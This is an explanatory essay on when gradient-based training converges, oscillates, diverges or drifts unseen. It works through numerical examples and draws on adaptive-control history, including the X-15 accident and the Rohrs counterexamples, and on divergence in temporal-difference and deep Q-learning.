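# Stability of gradient-based training and drift from intended behaviour

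## How step size and curvature decide whether gradient descent settles

Gradient descent looks for a low point of a function, such as a model's error, by repeatedly making the small change that would most reduce its value. Augustin-Louis Cauchy suggested the method in 1847, and its descendants now train nearly all neural networks. Progress is slow if the steps are too small, but steps that are too large overshoot the low point, and the next step, which starts from the overshot position, may overshoot by more.

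A model's parameters θ are the adjustable numbers that determine its outputs; a large language model has billions of them. The loss L(θ) is a single number that measures how badly the model does on its training data. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent moves the other way:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

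Here t counts the updates, and η, the step size or learning rate, multiplies the gradient in each one. Full-batch training computes the gradient from every training example. That takes a lot of computation, so most practical training uses a minibatch, a small sample drawn at random for each update.

The right-hand side of the update is a map from one set of parameters to another, and training applies it repeatedly. Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, studies training as this iterated map instead of approximating it by a continuous descent. The map is deterministic with full batches, as Farid (2026) sets out in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, and random with minibatches. A fixed point is a set of parameters that the update leaves unchanged, which in full-batch gradient descent is a point where the gradient is zero. A run settles if its parameters approach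 a fixed point.

Whether gradient descent settles depends on the step size and on the curvature of the loss, which is the rate at which its slope changes. For one parameter, curvature is the second derivative of the loss, and for many it is given by the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix scales without turning, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Each eigenvalue of the Hessian is the curvature of the loss along its eigenvector, and the largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness.

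### One parameter

The simplest loss with any curvature is L(x) = ½Sx², a bowl with its minimum at zero and curvature S everywhere. Its gradient is Sx, so one update gives

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηSxₜ = (1 − ηS)xₜ

and after t updates x has become (1 − ηS)ᵗ times its starting value. Everything depends on the multiplier 1 − ηS.

With S = 100 and a starting point of x = 1, a step size of 0.005 makes the multiplier 0.5, and x decays smoothly: 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125. At 0.015 the multiplier is −0.5, so x jumps across the minimum at every update but still gets closer to it: 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125. At 0.021 the multiplier is −1.1, and x moves further away with each jump: 1, −1.1, 1.21, −1.331. Its absolute value passes 100 at the 49th update. The borderline step size is 0.02, where x alternates between 1 and −1 forever.

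The limit is therefore η = 2/S. A step size of 1/S lands exactly on the minimum. A step size between 1/S and 2/S overshoots the minimum but still ends closer to it than it started, because the step covers less than twice the original distance. In the early 1990s, LeCun, Simard and Pearlmutter gave neural-network researchers this rule in *Automatic Learning Rate Maximization by On-Line Estimation of the Hessian's Eigenvectors*, stating that the best step size is the inverse of the curvature and that gradient descent diverges above twice that value.

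Recent work usually treats the step size η as fixed and uses the inequality to check whether the curvature stays below 2/η, which is called the stability threshold.

### Several parameters

Gradient descent on a quadratic loss in many dimensions separates into one-dimensional problems, one along each eigenvector of the Hessian. The coordinate along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ evolves independently of the others, with multiplier 1 − ηλ. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, illustrate this with curvatures of 20 and 1, which put the threshold at η = 0.1. Gradient descent converges with a step size of 0.09, but at 0.11 it diverges along the steep direction, and therefore overall, even though it still converges along the flat one.

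The effect is clearer when the curvatures are further apart. Suppose they are 1 and 100, and gradient descent starts one unit from the minimum in both directions.

| Step size η | Multiplier, steep direction | Multiplier, flat direction | Updates until both errors are below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.995 | 919 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 459 |
| 0.019 | −0.9 | 0.981 | 241 |
| 2/101 ≈ 0.0198 | −0.98 | 0.98 | 231 |
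| 0.021 | −1.1 | 0.979 | never |

Along the flat direction alone, gradient descent would converge at any step size below 2, and a step size of 1 would reach the minimum in a single update. Along the steep direction, it diverges at any step size above 0.02, so progress along the flat direction has to be slow. The best fixed step size is η = 2/(λ_min + λ_max), which makes the two multipliers equal in size. *Lectures on Optimization* (Chewi, 2026) gives the resulting rate as (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) per update, where κ, the condition number, is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, here 100. At a κ of 10,000, the same job would take about 23,000 updates.

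The loss is a poor guide to how far gradient descent still has to go. At η = 0.01, the first update removes the steep error and cuts the loss by 99%, from 50.5 to 0.49, but it moves the flat coordinate only 1% of the way to the minimum. *Why Momentum Really Works* describes the same general pattern of fast early progress along the steep directions, followed by slow progress along the others. In that article's example of fitting a polynomial to data, the slowest directions are also the most sensitive to noise in the data, which is one reason why stopping early can help.

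A falling loss doesn't prove that the step size is safe either. If η stays at 0.021, above the limit, but the steep coordinate starts at one millionth instead of one, the flat error shrinks while the steep error grows by 10% per update. The steep error is at first too small to noticeably affect the loss, which falls for 92 updates to about 2% of its starting value. The loss then rises, and by update 121 it is higher than when it started. This rise is avoided only if the steep coordinate starts at exactly zero, which practically never happens with a random start.

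Along a direction of negative curvature, where the loss curves downward, λ is negative and the multiplier exceeds 1 at every step size, so the parameters move away from the stationary point without oscillating. They diverge on a pure quadratic, but on a realistic loss this movement is often useful because it lets gradient descent leave a saddle point, a place with zero gradient that is a minimum in some directions and a maximum in others.

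Sharpness is hard to measure directly because the Hessian of a model with a million parameters has a trillion entries. LeCun and colleagues estimated the largest eigenvalue without computing the full matrix. They moved the parameters a small distance in a random direction, subtracted the old gradient from the new one, and divided the difference by the distance. The result approximates the Hessian times the direction. If this is repeated with each result as the next direction, the results turn towards the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, and their length approaches that eigenvalue. On two small networks for reading handwritten digits, they found largest eigenvalues between 80 and 400, depending on the network and its initial weights. By the quadratic rule, the largest usable step size was therefore between 0.005 and 0.025.

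### The descent lemma

Real losses are not quadratic, and the standard way to carry the 2/η limit over to them is the descent lemma. Suppose that the curvature nowhere exceeds some number K. Then the loss at a new point lies below a known parabola:

L(θ′) ≤ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)·(θ′ − θ) + (K/2)‖θ′ − θ‖²

where ‖·‖ means length. Put in the gradient descent update for θ′. The middle term becomes −η‖∇L‖², the gain from going downhill, and the last becomes (Kη²/2)‖∇L‖², the most that curvature can take back. Together they give

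L(θₜ₊₁) ≤ L(θₜ) − η(1 − ηK/2)‖∇L(θₜ)‖²

So the loss falls at every update as long as η is below 2/K and the gradient is not zero. The guaranteed drop is largest at η = 1/K.

This lemma doesn't require a bowl-shaped loss or a unique minimum, so it is more general than the quadratic calculation. Chewi also uses it to show that, for η up to 1/K, the smallest gradient norm over N updates is at most √(2(L₀ − L_min)/(ηN)), where L₀ is the starting loss and L_min the lowest possible one. The gradient must therefore become small at some point, but this can be slow, because cutting the bound by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many updates. The lemma doesn't determine which flat spot the run finds, or whether it is a good one.

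The proof depends mostly on the assumption about K. Textbooks usually assume that the bound holds everywhere, which is more than the proof needs. *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026) requires it only on a convex region containing the old point and the new one, and *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) notes that such analyses generally need it only near the path that the run takes. Even so, nobody knows that path until the run has taken it. When Cohen and colleagues followed the loss of a standard image-recognition network downhill in very fine steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6, which reduced the largest step size that the threshold allows from about 0.32 to 0.0009.

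### Linear stability analysis

Linear stability analysis also applies to many training rules other than plain gradient descent. It treats the rule as a map θ → F(θ) with a fixed point θ* and judges the stability of θ* solely from a linear approximation. Near θ*, a small displacement δ evolves approximately as δₜ₊₁ = Jδₜ, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of F at θ*. If every eigenvalue of J has absolute value below 1, all sufficiently small displacements shrink to zero. *Towards Understanding Adam Convergence on Highly Degenerate Polynomials* (2026) states this criterion. For gradient descent, J is I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian. Its eigenvalues are the multipliers 1 − ηλ, so the criterion gives the same 2/η threshold.

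The circle matters because eigenvalues can be complex. Momentum, a common variant, steps along a running sum of past gradients, with each older gradient's weight multiplied by β at every update. Each direction then has a position and a velocity, so J has a two-by-two block for each direction, and the error can spiral in instead of shrinking along a line. At β = 0.9 and ηλ = 1, the two eigenvalues are about 0.45 ± 0.84i, with size 0.95. Momentum also changes the threshold. Cohen and colleagues put it at (2 + 2β)/η for standard momentum, which is 3.8/η at β = 0.9. For Nesterov's version they put it at (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)η), which is about 1.36/η at the same β and lower than for gradient descent without momentum.

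If all the eigenvalues are inside the unit circle, the error eventually decays, but it may grow first. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has both eigenvalues at 0.5, yet it sends the displacement (0, 1) to (10, 0.5). This initial growth can't happen in gradient descent, because the Hessian is symmetric, but it can happen with rules that do not follow the gradient of a single loss. In directions with no curvature, the multiplier is exactly 1, on the circle rather than inside it, so a displacement neither grows nor shrinks. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) follows the usual practice of leaving these directions out of the test and calls a minimum linearly stable if its sharpness is below 2/η.

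The linear approximation holds only near the fixed point. Hofmann fully analyses the loss ¼(x² − 1)², which has two equally good minima at x = 1 and x = −1, each with curvature 2. Under linear analysis, both are stable for any step size below 1, and 0.5 looks ideal because the multiplier there is zero. But at that step size, only starting points within √5 ≈ 2.24 of the origin converge. A run from 2.3 goes to −2.6, 5.2, −62 and then about 118,000. At step sizes between 0.83 and 1, the loss can rise before a run converges.

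A linear analysis can also be too pessimistic when curvature changes along the path. Tarmoun and colleagues use the loss e⁻ˣy², a valley along the x-axis that flattens as x grows. With η = 1, starting at x = −0.5 and y = 0.1, the curvature across the valley is 3.3 against a threshold of 2, so a linear analysis at that point predicts that y will oscillate with endlessly growing size. The oscillations do grow at first, and the loss rises from 0.016 to 0.086, 0.40 and 1.04. But they also push x forward into the flatter part of the valley, where the curvature is below the threshold, and the loss then falls to 0.37, 0.022 and 0.006.

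This analysis still leaves out randomness. A minibatch step can point uphill on the full loss, so, as *Machine Learning* (2025) notes, the descent lemma does not apply to it directly, and a random map needs its own definition of stability.

### Four ways a run can turn out

"Unstable" covers several different things in writing about training, and they call for different measurements.

Numerical divergence is the form of instability that is easiest to spot in the logs, because the parameters grow until the computer can no longer represent them. In Hofmann's example, the run that starts at 2.3 exceeds the largest number that single-precision arithmetic can hold by its sixth update.

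In a bounded oscillation, the parameter neither settles nor diverges. If the step size in the same example is raised to 1.1, just past the threshold, both minima become unstable, but the parameter does not escape. From a start near x = 1, it ends up alternating between about 0.81, where the curvature is 0.99, and 1.12, where it is 2.74. These curvatures lie on either side of the threshold 2/η, which is 1.82 at this step size. Hofmann shows that this two-point cycle attracts nearby runs up to a step size of about 1.24. Larger step sizes produce cycles of four, eight and more points, then chaotic motion from about 1.30, and general escape only beyond 2. Crossing the threshold therefore does not always cause divergence, and real networks often cross it without diverging. Farid trained a small transformer, the architecture behind language models, that did not diverge even though several curvatures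 were 5% to 14% above 2/η.

A run can also settle at an unintended solution. Suppose the designers of the two-minimum example wanted x = 1. Starting from 1.9 with a step size of 0.1, the run converges there. With a step size of 0.5, the first update jumps past the origin to −0.58, and the next three move to −0.77, −0.93 and −0.99, towards x = −1. The loss falls at every update and ends at zero, as it would have at x = 1.

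Stability can also determine which minimum gradient descent settles at. Every pair of numbers with product 1 minimises ½(xy − 1)², but the sharpness at such a pair is x² + y², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). With η = 0.1, the stability threshold 2/η is 20, so a run can settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1). *Product-Stability* (2026) restates the classical result that gradient descent moves away from a minimum whose sharpness exceeds the threshold, even from a start arbitrarily close to it. The choice of minimum is harmless here because both pairs give the same product. In a large network, however, solutions that agree on the training data can behave differently on other inputs, and low sharpness does not guarantee the behaviour the designers intended.

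In the last outcome, behaviour drifts while the loss looks normal. This can happen along flat directions, where the multiplier is 1 and updates do not shrink a displacement. Let the full loss be ½x², and let y be a second parameter that affects something the designers care about but the loss does not measure. Suppose that half of the minibatches have loss ½x² + y and the other half ½x² − y. The gradients in y cancel on average, but a particular sequence of draws usually leaves a remainder, so y drifts randomly. With η = 0.01, y has typically moved about 1 unit after 10,000 updates, while x sits at its minimum and the full loss stays at zero. Checks on sharpness, gradient size and full training loss would not register the change, so detecting it requires measuring y.

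## Adaptive controllers that became unstable, 1958 to 1985

Control engineers encountered unstable gradient rules long before neural networks were large enough to exhibit them. By the 1950s, high-performance aircraft flew at such varied speeds and altitudes that no single controller setting suited them all. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace adaptive control largely to the resulting need for a controller that adjusts its own settings in flight.

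The system under control, such as an aircraft, is called the plant. Its output y should follow the pilot's command r. A reference model is an equation for the response to r that the designers want, yₘ, and the tracking error is e = y − yₘ. Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Adaptive Control*, draw the controller as two loops. The inner loop is ordinary feedback, which multiplies signals by adjustable numbers called gains, and the outer loop changes those gains. Language-model training has the same arrangement when a controller tunes a penalty during training.

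In 1958, Whitaker and colleagues proposed what became known as the MIT rule for the outer loop. For an adjustable gain θ, it is

dθ/dt = −γe ∂e/∂θ

This is gradient descent on ½e², run continuously instead of in separate updates. The adaptation gain γ sets how fast θ changes, much as the step size does in gradient descent.

### The MIT rule on a second-order plant

Continuous gradient descent on a fixed convex quadratic never overshoots, however large γ is. The MIT rule can overshoot because the plant takes time to respond, so the error at any moment partly reflects earlier values of θ.

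A standard textbook example has one adjustable gain, which multiplies the command before it reaches the plant:

y″ + a₁y′ + a₂y = bθr

Here a₁ and a₂ describe how the plant responds, and b is positive but unknown. The reference model has the same left-hand side but only r on the right, so the correct gain is θ = 1/b. The derivative ∂e/∂θ is proportional to yₘ, and absorbing the unknown constant into γ gives the rule θ′ = −γeyₘ.

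Now hold the command constant and let yₘ settle at r/a₂. Subtracting the model's equation from the plant's, differentiating once and putting in the rule for θ′ gives

e‴ + a₁e″ + a₂e′ + μe = 0, with μ = γbr²/a₂

The error decays if every root of s³ + a₁s² + a₂s + μ has a negative real part, which is the continuous-time counterpart of requiring eigenvalues to lie inside the unit circle. At the stability boundary, two roots are purely imaginary. Substituting s = iω gives ω² = a₂ and μ = a₁a₂, so the loop is stable only while μ is below a₁a₂.

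μ grows with the square of the command. With a₁ = a₂ = b = 1 and γ = 0.1, the stability limit is a command of about 3.16. At a command of 1, the error decays with a time constant of about 9 seconds, and an engineer might think the adaptation too slow. At a command of 4, the error oscillates with a period of 5.6 seconds, and its amplitude nearly doubles each cycle. The plant and the rule are the same in both cases, but a larger command makes the error more sensitive to θ, which raises the curvature of ½e² as a function of θ.

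On a first-order plant, the same calculation gives s² + as + μ, which is stable for every positive μ. The limit comes from the second-order plant's extra lag. Annaswamy and Fradkov also link the rule's instability to lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameters. Dividing the update by yₘ² plus a small constant removes most of the dependence on the command. In this example, it keeps μ below γ, so any γ below 1 is safe at every constant command. But the safe value still depends on a₁, a₂ and b, which the designer of an adaptive controller may not know.

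### The X-15 accident

The best-known crash involving an adaptive controller was the X-15's, and it did not involve the MIT rule. Slides from Lund University list a "self-oscillating" system from Honeywell on the X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, and MIT's model-reference system as a trial on the F-101A fighter.

The Honeywell system also had a reference model, but it set its gain by raising it until the control loop began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability, and was designed to hold it there, as NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes. The gain had to be high in thin air, where the control surfaces had little effect, and low in dense air. A device called the gain changer measured the oscillation within a narrow band of frequencies and reduced the gain if the amplitude was too large.

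Errors in that measurement could make the gain too low or too high. Thompson and Welsh explain in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* that turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own movements contained frequencies in the same band, which pushed the gain too low. Large, slow signals could saturate the electronics and mask the oscillation, and the gain then rose past its critical value. NASA reported two flights on which saturation briefly left the aircraft uncontrollable in roll, because the same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll.

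Both errors occurred on 15 November 1967. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, starts its timeline one minute after launch, when arcing in an experiment's motor disturbed the electrical system. The noise drove the gains down. The controller engaged the small rockets that steer the aircraft in thin air only when gain was high, so it switched them off for most of the time near the top of the flight, without warning the pilot, Michael Adams. Adams took manual control of the rockets but apparently misread an attitude display. The aircraft turned until it was flying sideways, and at about 240,000 feet it entered a spin.

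During the spin, large commands and fast rotation masked the signal that should have reduced the gains, so the gains rose to their maximum. The aircraft came out of the spin, but the gains were now far too high for the thickening air. Seven seconds later the tail surfaces began to swing back and forth at their top speed of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that, and Adams died.

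According to Aviation Week (1968), the accident board found that an extreme deviation in heading led to a complete loss of control, and that divergent oscillations then destroyed the aircraft. Thompson and Welsh wrote that the adaptive concept was not solely to blame, since faster actuators or separate surfaces for pitch and roll would have prevented this particular problem. But they did not absolve it, because in theory it was supposed to cope with such practical compromises.

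Barshi and colleagues traced the start of the accident to the experimental equipment, which had not been required to pass environmental tests, and faulted both the aircraft's design and ground control for failing to alert the pilot. But they attributed the final structural failure to oscillations that the adaptive system induced, and thought Adams would probably have prevented them if he had disengaged it. The original board had also speculated about spatial disorientation, but Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that it affected Adams's flying during the boost phase or the experimental manoeuvres.

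The X-15 Flight 3-65 accident is a single case, and the aircraft's adaptive control system had been reliable over 65 flights. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace accident to kill crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. But the system's benefit had been modest, since pilots rated the adaptive X-15 about the same as the two with fixed-gain systems, except in thin air.

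### Deriving the update from a stability proof

Even before the crash, researchers had started looking for update rules with a proof of stability. They used a Lyapunov function, a quantity that, like energy in a system that can only lose it, never increases as the system runs. It is zero at the desired state and positive everywhere else. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe a series of papers from 1963 to 1974 in which this approach replaced the plain gradient as the foundation of adaptive control.

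A first-order plant shows how the method works. Let the plant be y′ = −ay + bu, with b positive, and let the controller set its input to u = kᵣr − k_y y. The reference model is yₘ′ = −aₘyₘ + bₘr. Some pair of gains would make the plant match the model exactly. Write p and q for the differences between the current kᵣ and k_y and those ideal values. Then the error obeys

e′ = −aₘe + b(pr − qy)

As a candidate Lyapunov function, take the squared error plus the squared gain errors, suitably weighted:

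V = ½e² + (b/2γ)(p² + q²)

Its rate of change contains −aₘe², which is never positive, and cross terms such as bper, whose sign nobody can know because p and q are unknown. The designer therefore chooses the update that cancels the cross terms:

kᵣ′ = −γer and k_y′ = γey

This leaves V′ = −aₘe². V can't increase, so the error and the gains stay bounded, and for any bounded command the error goes to zero. Unlike the result for the MIT rule, this holds for every positive γ and for commands of any size.

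The cancellation is harder to arrange on other plants. According to course notes from Lund University, such designs typically need a strictly positive real transfer function, which few systems have. Roughly, the plant's output must never lag a sinusoidal input by 90 degrees or more, and the second-order plant above does not meet this condition. It took until the late 1970s to extend the proofs to a broad class of plants with only the input and output measured. *Adaptive Control of Single-Input, Single-Output Linear Systems* (1978) gave a design that was stable from any starting point and had no steady-state tracking error, for a linear plant that was fixed but essentially unknown.

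The proof also does not show that the gains reach their ideal values. V′ contains e but neither p nor q, so once the error is zero nothing moves the gains towards those values. For a plant with a = 1 and b = 2 and a reference model with aₘ = bₘ = 3, the ideal gains are k_y = 1 and kᵣ = 1.5, but under a constant command k_y = 20 and kᵣ = 20.5 give the same settled output. The pairs that give this output form a flat direction of the kind in which gradient descent has a multiplier of 1.

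### The Rohrs counterexamples

Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein presented their counterexamples in 1982 and published them in full in 1985. Every physical plant has fast dynamics that the designer leaves out, and they examined the effects of these dynamics. Annaswamy and Fradkov credit this work with showing that neither gradient rules nor Lyapunov rules were robust to unmodelled dynamics or bounded disturbances.

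The designer's model was the first-order plant just described, with transfer function 2/(s + 1). A transfer function describes how a system responds to inputs at each frequency. The true plant had an extra factor of 229/(s² + 30s + 229), which barely affects slow signals but delays and weakens fast ones. These extra dynamics are well damped and about 15 times as fast as the modelled part, so leaving them out looks reasonable.

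With the gains fixed at their ideal values, the true loop would have been stable. Its characteristic polynomial is s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458k_y. By the same border condition as before, the constant term must stay below 31 × 259 = 8,029, so k_y must stay below about 17, well above its ideal value of 1. In the first-order model, however, every positive k_y is stable, and nothing in the proof keeps the adaptation from raising k_y past 17.

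One of their commands was 0.3 + 1.85 sin(16.1t), a small constant plus a sinusoid of about 2.6 cycles per second. At that frequency the true plant lags by 180 degrees, so the sinusoidal part of the output moves in the opposite direction to the command. The product er is then negative on average and ey is positive, so the update rules raise both gains. Higher gains would reduce the error in the first-order model, but in the true plant they make the opposing movement larger, and the gains keep rising until the loop is unstable.

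Rohrs and colleagues found that a disturbance on the measured output could cause the same instability at any frequency, even as a constant offset. This is harder to dismiss than the sinusoidal command, which an engineer could call unfair because it is over five times as fast as anything the reference model is meant to follow and a filter could have removed it.

Suppose the command is zero and the sensor adds a constant offset of 1 to the output. Then yₘ is zero and e equals y, so k_y′ = γy² and the gain k_y can never decrease. The measured output settles near 1/(1 + 2k_y). A higher gain shrinks this value but never brings it to zero, so the gain keeps rising. Starting from k_y = 1 with γ = 1, it reaches 17 after about two hours. In that time the measured error, which the controller is designed to reduce, falls from 0.33 to 0.03, so performance by this measure improves until the system fails.

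### Remedies and their costs

Researchers in the 1980s responded by changing either the command or the update rule. A command is persistently exciting if, over every time window of some fixed length, it makes the plant's signals vary in enough independent ways to determine all the gains. With such a command, the flat direction disappears, the gains converge exponentially to their ideal values, and a small disturbance moves them only slightly. The drawback is that the plant must be kept in motion, which would be uncomfortable for passengers in an aircraft. The excitation must also stay at frequencies where the model is accurate. Rohrs's sinusoid is persistently exciting by the usual definition but still drives the gains towards instability.

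Leakage adds a small pull on the gain towards zero or a prior guess. With a pull towards zero, the rule becomes k_y′ = γ(ey − σk_y). In the sensor example with σ = 0.01, the gain stops at about 2.6. The pull also acts on correct gains, so the controller generally no longer tracks exactly, even without a disturbance. If the plant needs feedback to be stable, the gain can decay during quiet periods until the plant starts to run away. The growing error then pushes the gain back up, and the cycle can repeat. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare such changes to the update rule with regularisation in machine learning, which adds a penalty to the loss to keep parameters from growing.

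A dead zone stops adaptation whenever the error is below a chosen size. With a dead zone of 0.2, the gain in the sensor example stops rising at 2. The controller then never corrects errors smaller than 0.2, including those that adaptation could have removed. The designer also needs a good estimate of how large the disturbances will be, because any dead zone below about 0.029 would let the gain pass 17 before adaptation stopped.

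Projection keeps the gains inside a fixed region by cancelling any part of an update that would take them outside it. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues used it in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear plants whose full state can be measured. Projection doesn't change updates in the interior of the region, so it doesn't reduce accuracy there. But the designer must know in advance a region that contains good gains and excludes dangerous ones. A cap of 10 on k_y would have been enough for Rohrs's plant, but a designer who trusted the first-order model would have had no reason to choose 10 over 100.

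## Learning rules that follow no single loss, 1995 to 2018

Near a minimum with positive curvature, gradient descent is stable at any small enough step size. This guarantee requires the update to be the gradient of one fixed function, and two widely used families of learning rules don't meet that condition. In value learning, a model trains towards targets computed partly from its own predictions. In two-player training, two sets of parameters change at once, each according to its own objective.

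Write such a rule as θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + ηv(θₜ), and let A be the Jacobian of v at a fixed point. If v came from a single loss, A would be symmetric, because second derivatives do not depend on the order of differentiation, and its eigenvalues would be real. Without that symmetry, an eigenvalue can be complex, a + ib, and its multiplier is 1 + η(a + ib). If a is negative, the multiplier lies inside the unit circle when

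η < 2|a|/(a² + b²)

*The Numerics of GANs* (Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger, 2017) derives this limit for two-player training. When b = 0, it reduces to the classical limit. If a is positive, or if a is zero and b is not, the multiplier lies outside the circle at every positive step size. Neither case can occur at a minimum of a loss.

### Value learning and the two-state example

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards. Its policy is the probability distribution it draws actions from. A value function v(s) predicts the total reward that will follow from state s under a given policy, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γᵏ. The discount factor γ is a number below 1, unrelated to the adaptation gain in the previous section.

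Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1988, updates the value function after each move from a state s to a next state s′ with reward r:

w ← w + ηδ∇v(s), where δ = r + γv(s′) − v(s)

The target r + γv(s′) is partly a prediction, so using it is called bootstrapping. The rule treats the target as fixed, although the target depends on the same weights w, so the rule is not gradient descent on δ². Settai, Kozuno and Ito (2026), in *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD*, note that the average update need not be the gradient of any fixed objective. The method can still work very well. In the 1990s, Gerald Tesauro combined it with neural networks and self-play to produce a program that, according to *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015), ultimately became the world's best backgammon player.

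Most problems have too many states to store a separate value for each, so the learner computes the values from shared weights, which is called function approximation. Updating the value of one state then changes the values of others, possibly including the value used in the update's own target. Off-policy data, such as old recordings, come from behaviour that differs from the policy being evaluated. Sutton and Andrew Barto call the combination of bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy data the "deadly triad".

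A two-state example shows why. It comes from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, whose *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* gives the main convergence theorem for TD learning. All rewards are zero, so the correct values are zero. The two states have features 1 and 2 and share one weight, which makes their values w and 2w, and the first state always leads to the second. An update at the first state has δ = 2γw − w, and so

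w ← [1 + η(2γ − 1)]w

When γ exceeds ½, the weight w grows at every positive step size η. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1, it grows about 11,500-fold in 100 updates. Cutting η to 0.01 slows the growth, but w still grows about 17,000-fold in 1,000 updates. A rule with a single weight always performs gradient descent on some function, but here that function is −½(2γ − 1)w², which has a maximum at w = 0 and no minimum.

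Whether w converges depends on how often each state appears in the data. Suppose the process has a 90% chance of staying in the second state at each step and otherwise ends. At γ = 0.99, an update at the first state adds 0.98ηw to the weight, and an update at the second subtracts 0.436ηw on average. An agent that follows the process makes an average of ten updates at the second state for each one at the first, so w shrinks to zero. With a dataset that gives equally many updates at the two states, each pair adds a net 0.544ηw, and w diverges.

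### Baird's counterexample and the on-policy proof

The two-state model can represent the correct values, but it cannot change one value without changing the other. Removing this limit does not necessarily help, as Baird showed in *Residual Algorithms* (1995). The usual form of Baird's counterexample has seven states and eight weights, which can represent any set of state values. Six outer states have values 2wᵢ + w₀, and the seventh has value w₇ + 2w₀. Every state leads to the seventh, and all rewards are zero. The algorithm updates all seven states equally often, although an agent that followed these transitions would spend almost all its time in the seventh.

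If the outer states all have the same TD error δ, one sweep over them raises each outer value by 10ηδ, with 4ηδ coming from the state's own weight and 6ηδ from the shared weight w₀. The same sweep raises the value of the seventh state, which is the target, by 12ηδ, because w₀ counts double there. The target therefore moves away faster than the predictions approach it, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likens to a network "chasing its own tail". The seventh state's own update barely counteracts this, because its TD error at γ = 0.99 is only 1% of its value. Overall, one combination of the weights grows by a factor of about 1 + 1.67η per sweep.

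No loss could produce these updates as gradient steps, because the effect of w₁ on the change to w₀ would then equal the effect of w₀ on the change to w₁. Raising w₁ by one unit lowers the sweep's change to w₀ by 2η, but raising w₀ by one unit increases the change to w₁ by 1.96η.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that TD learning does converge, with probability 1, if the data come from the policy itself, the values are weighted sums of fixed features and the step size decays at a suitable rate. Their proof measures the distance between two value functions by the squared difference at each state, weighted by how often the policy visits that state. Replacing every value by its target shrinks this distance by at least a factor of γ. This works because the next state has the same long-run distribution as the current one, so averaging over next states cannot enlarge the distance. Finding the closest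 function that the features can represent cannot enlarge it either. The combined operation therefore has a single fixed point w*, and the average update satisfies

(w − w*) · (average update) ≤ −(1 − γ)‖v_w − v_w*‖²

The update therefore points towards w* on average, so the squared distance ‖w − w*‖² can act as a Lyapunov function even though there is no loss to descend.

The step about the next state's distribution fails off-policy. In both counterexamples, states that receive many updates lead to a state that receives too few. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed that for any sampling distribution other than the policy's own, some process and some features make the method diverge. *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (2025) proves that the unmodified rule still converges off-policy for a class of processes whose transitions run equally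 often in both directions, unlike the one-way transitions above.

On-policy training can converge to inaccurate value estimates, because the error at w* can be up to 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error the features allow, or 100 times at γ = 0.99. The theorem also doesn't cover neural networks. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy gave a nonlinear example that diverged even on-policy, but they called it somewhat contrived and left open whether standard networks could diverge too.

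### How often deep Q-networks diverge

Q-learning estimates a value q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, and computes its target as if the agent will next choose the action with the highest estimate. *Gradient Descent for General Reinforcement Learning* lists it among several algorithms that diverge, or oscillate between the best and worst possible policies, on simple counterexamples. A deep Q-network (DQN) combines Q-learning with a neural network and a store of past experience, so it has all three parts of the deadly triad. Yet DQNs learned to play many Atari games.

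Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, measured how often such networks diverge. They trained 336 variants on 57 Atari games, three times each. They clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 and used a discount factor of 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in magnitude. They called any larger estimate soft divergence. No run produced values too large for the computer to represent, but 61% of the runs with plain Q-learning diverged softly, and estimates often passed a million before falling back below 100.

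Soft divergence was less common with less bootstrapping. It occurred in 94% of the plain Q-learning runs whose targets used one real reward before the prediction, and in 21% of those that used ten. Sampling the stored experience more unevenly, which makes training more off-policy, raised the rate from 52% to 77%. Larger networks diverged more often than small ones (67% against 53%), although they also played better. Across all the variants, unrealistic values tended to go with poor play.

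Estimates also recover from huge values in a small extension of the two-state example. Van Hasselt and colleagues added a second learnable number u, making the values w(1 + u) and w(2 + u), and the estimates first grew and then converged to zero. With the 90% process above and equal sampling, growth in w raises u, which lowers the ratio of the two values from 2 towards 1. With small updates from w = 1 and u = 0, w rises to about 4.7 and starts to shrink once u passes 5.3, although a linear analysis at that starting point would predict endless growth.

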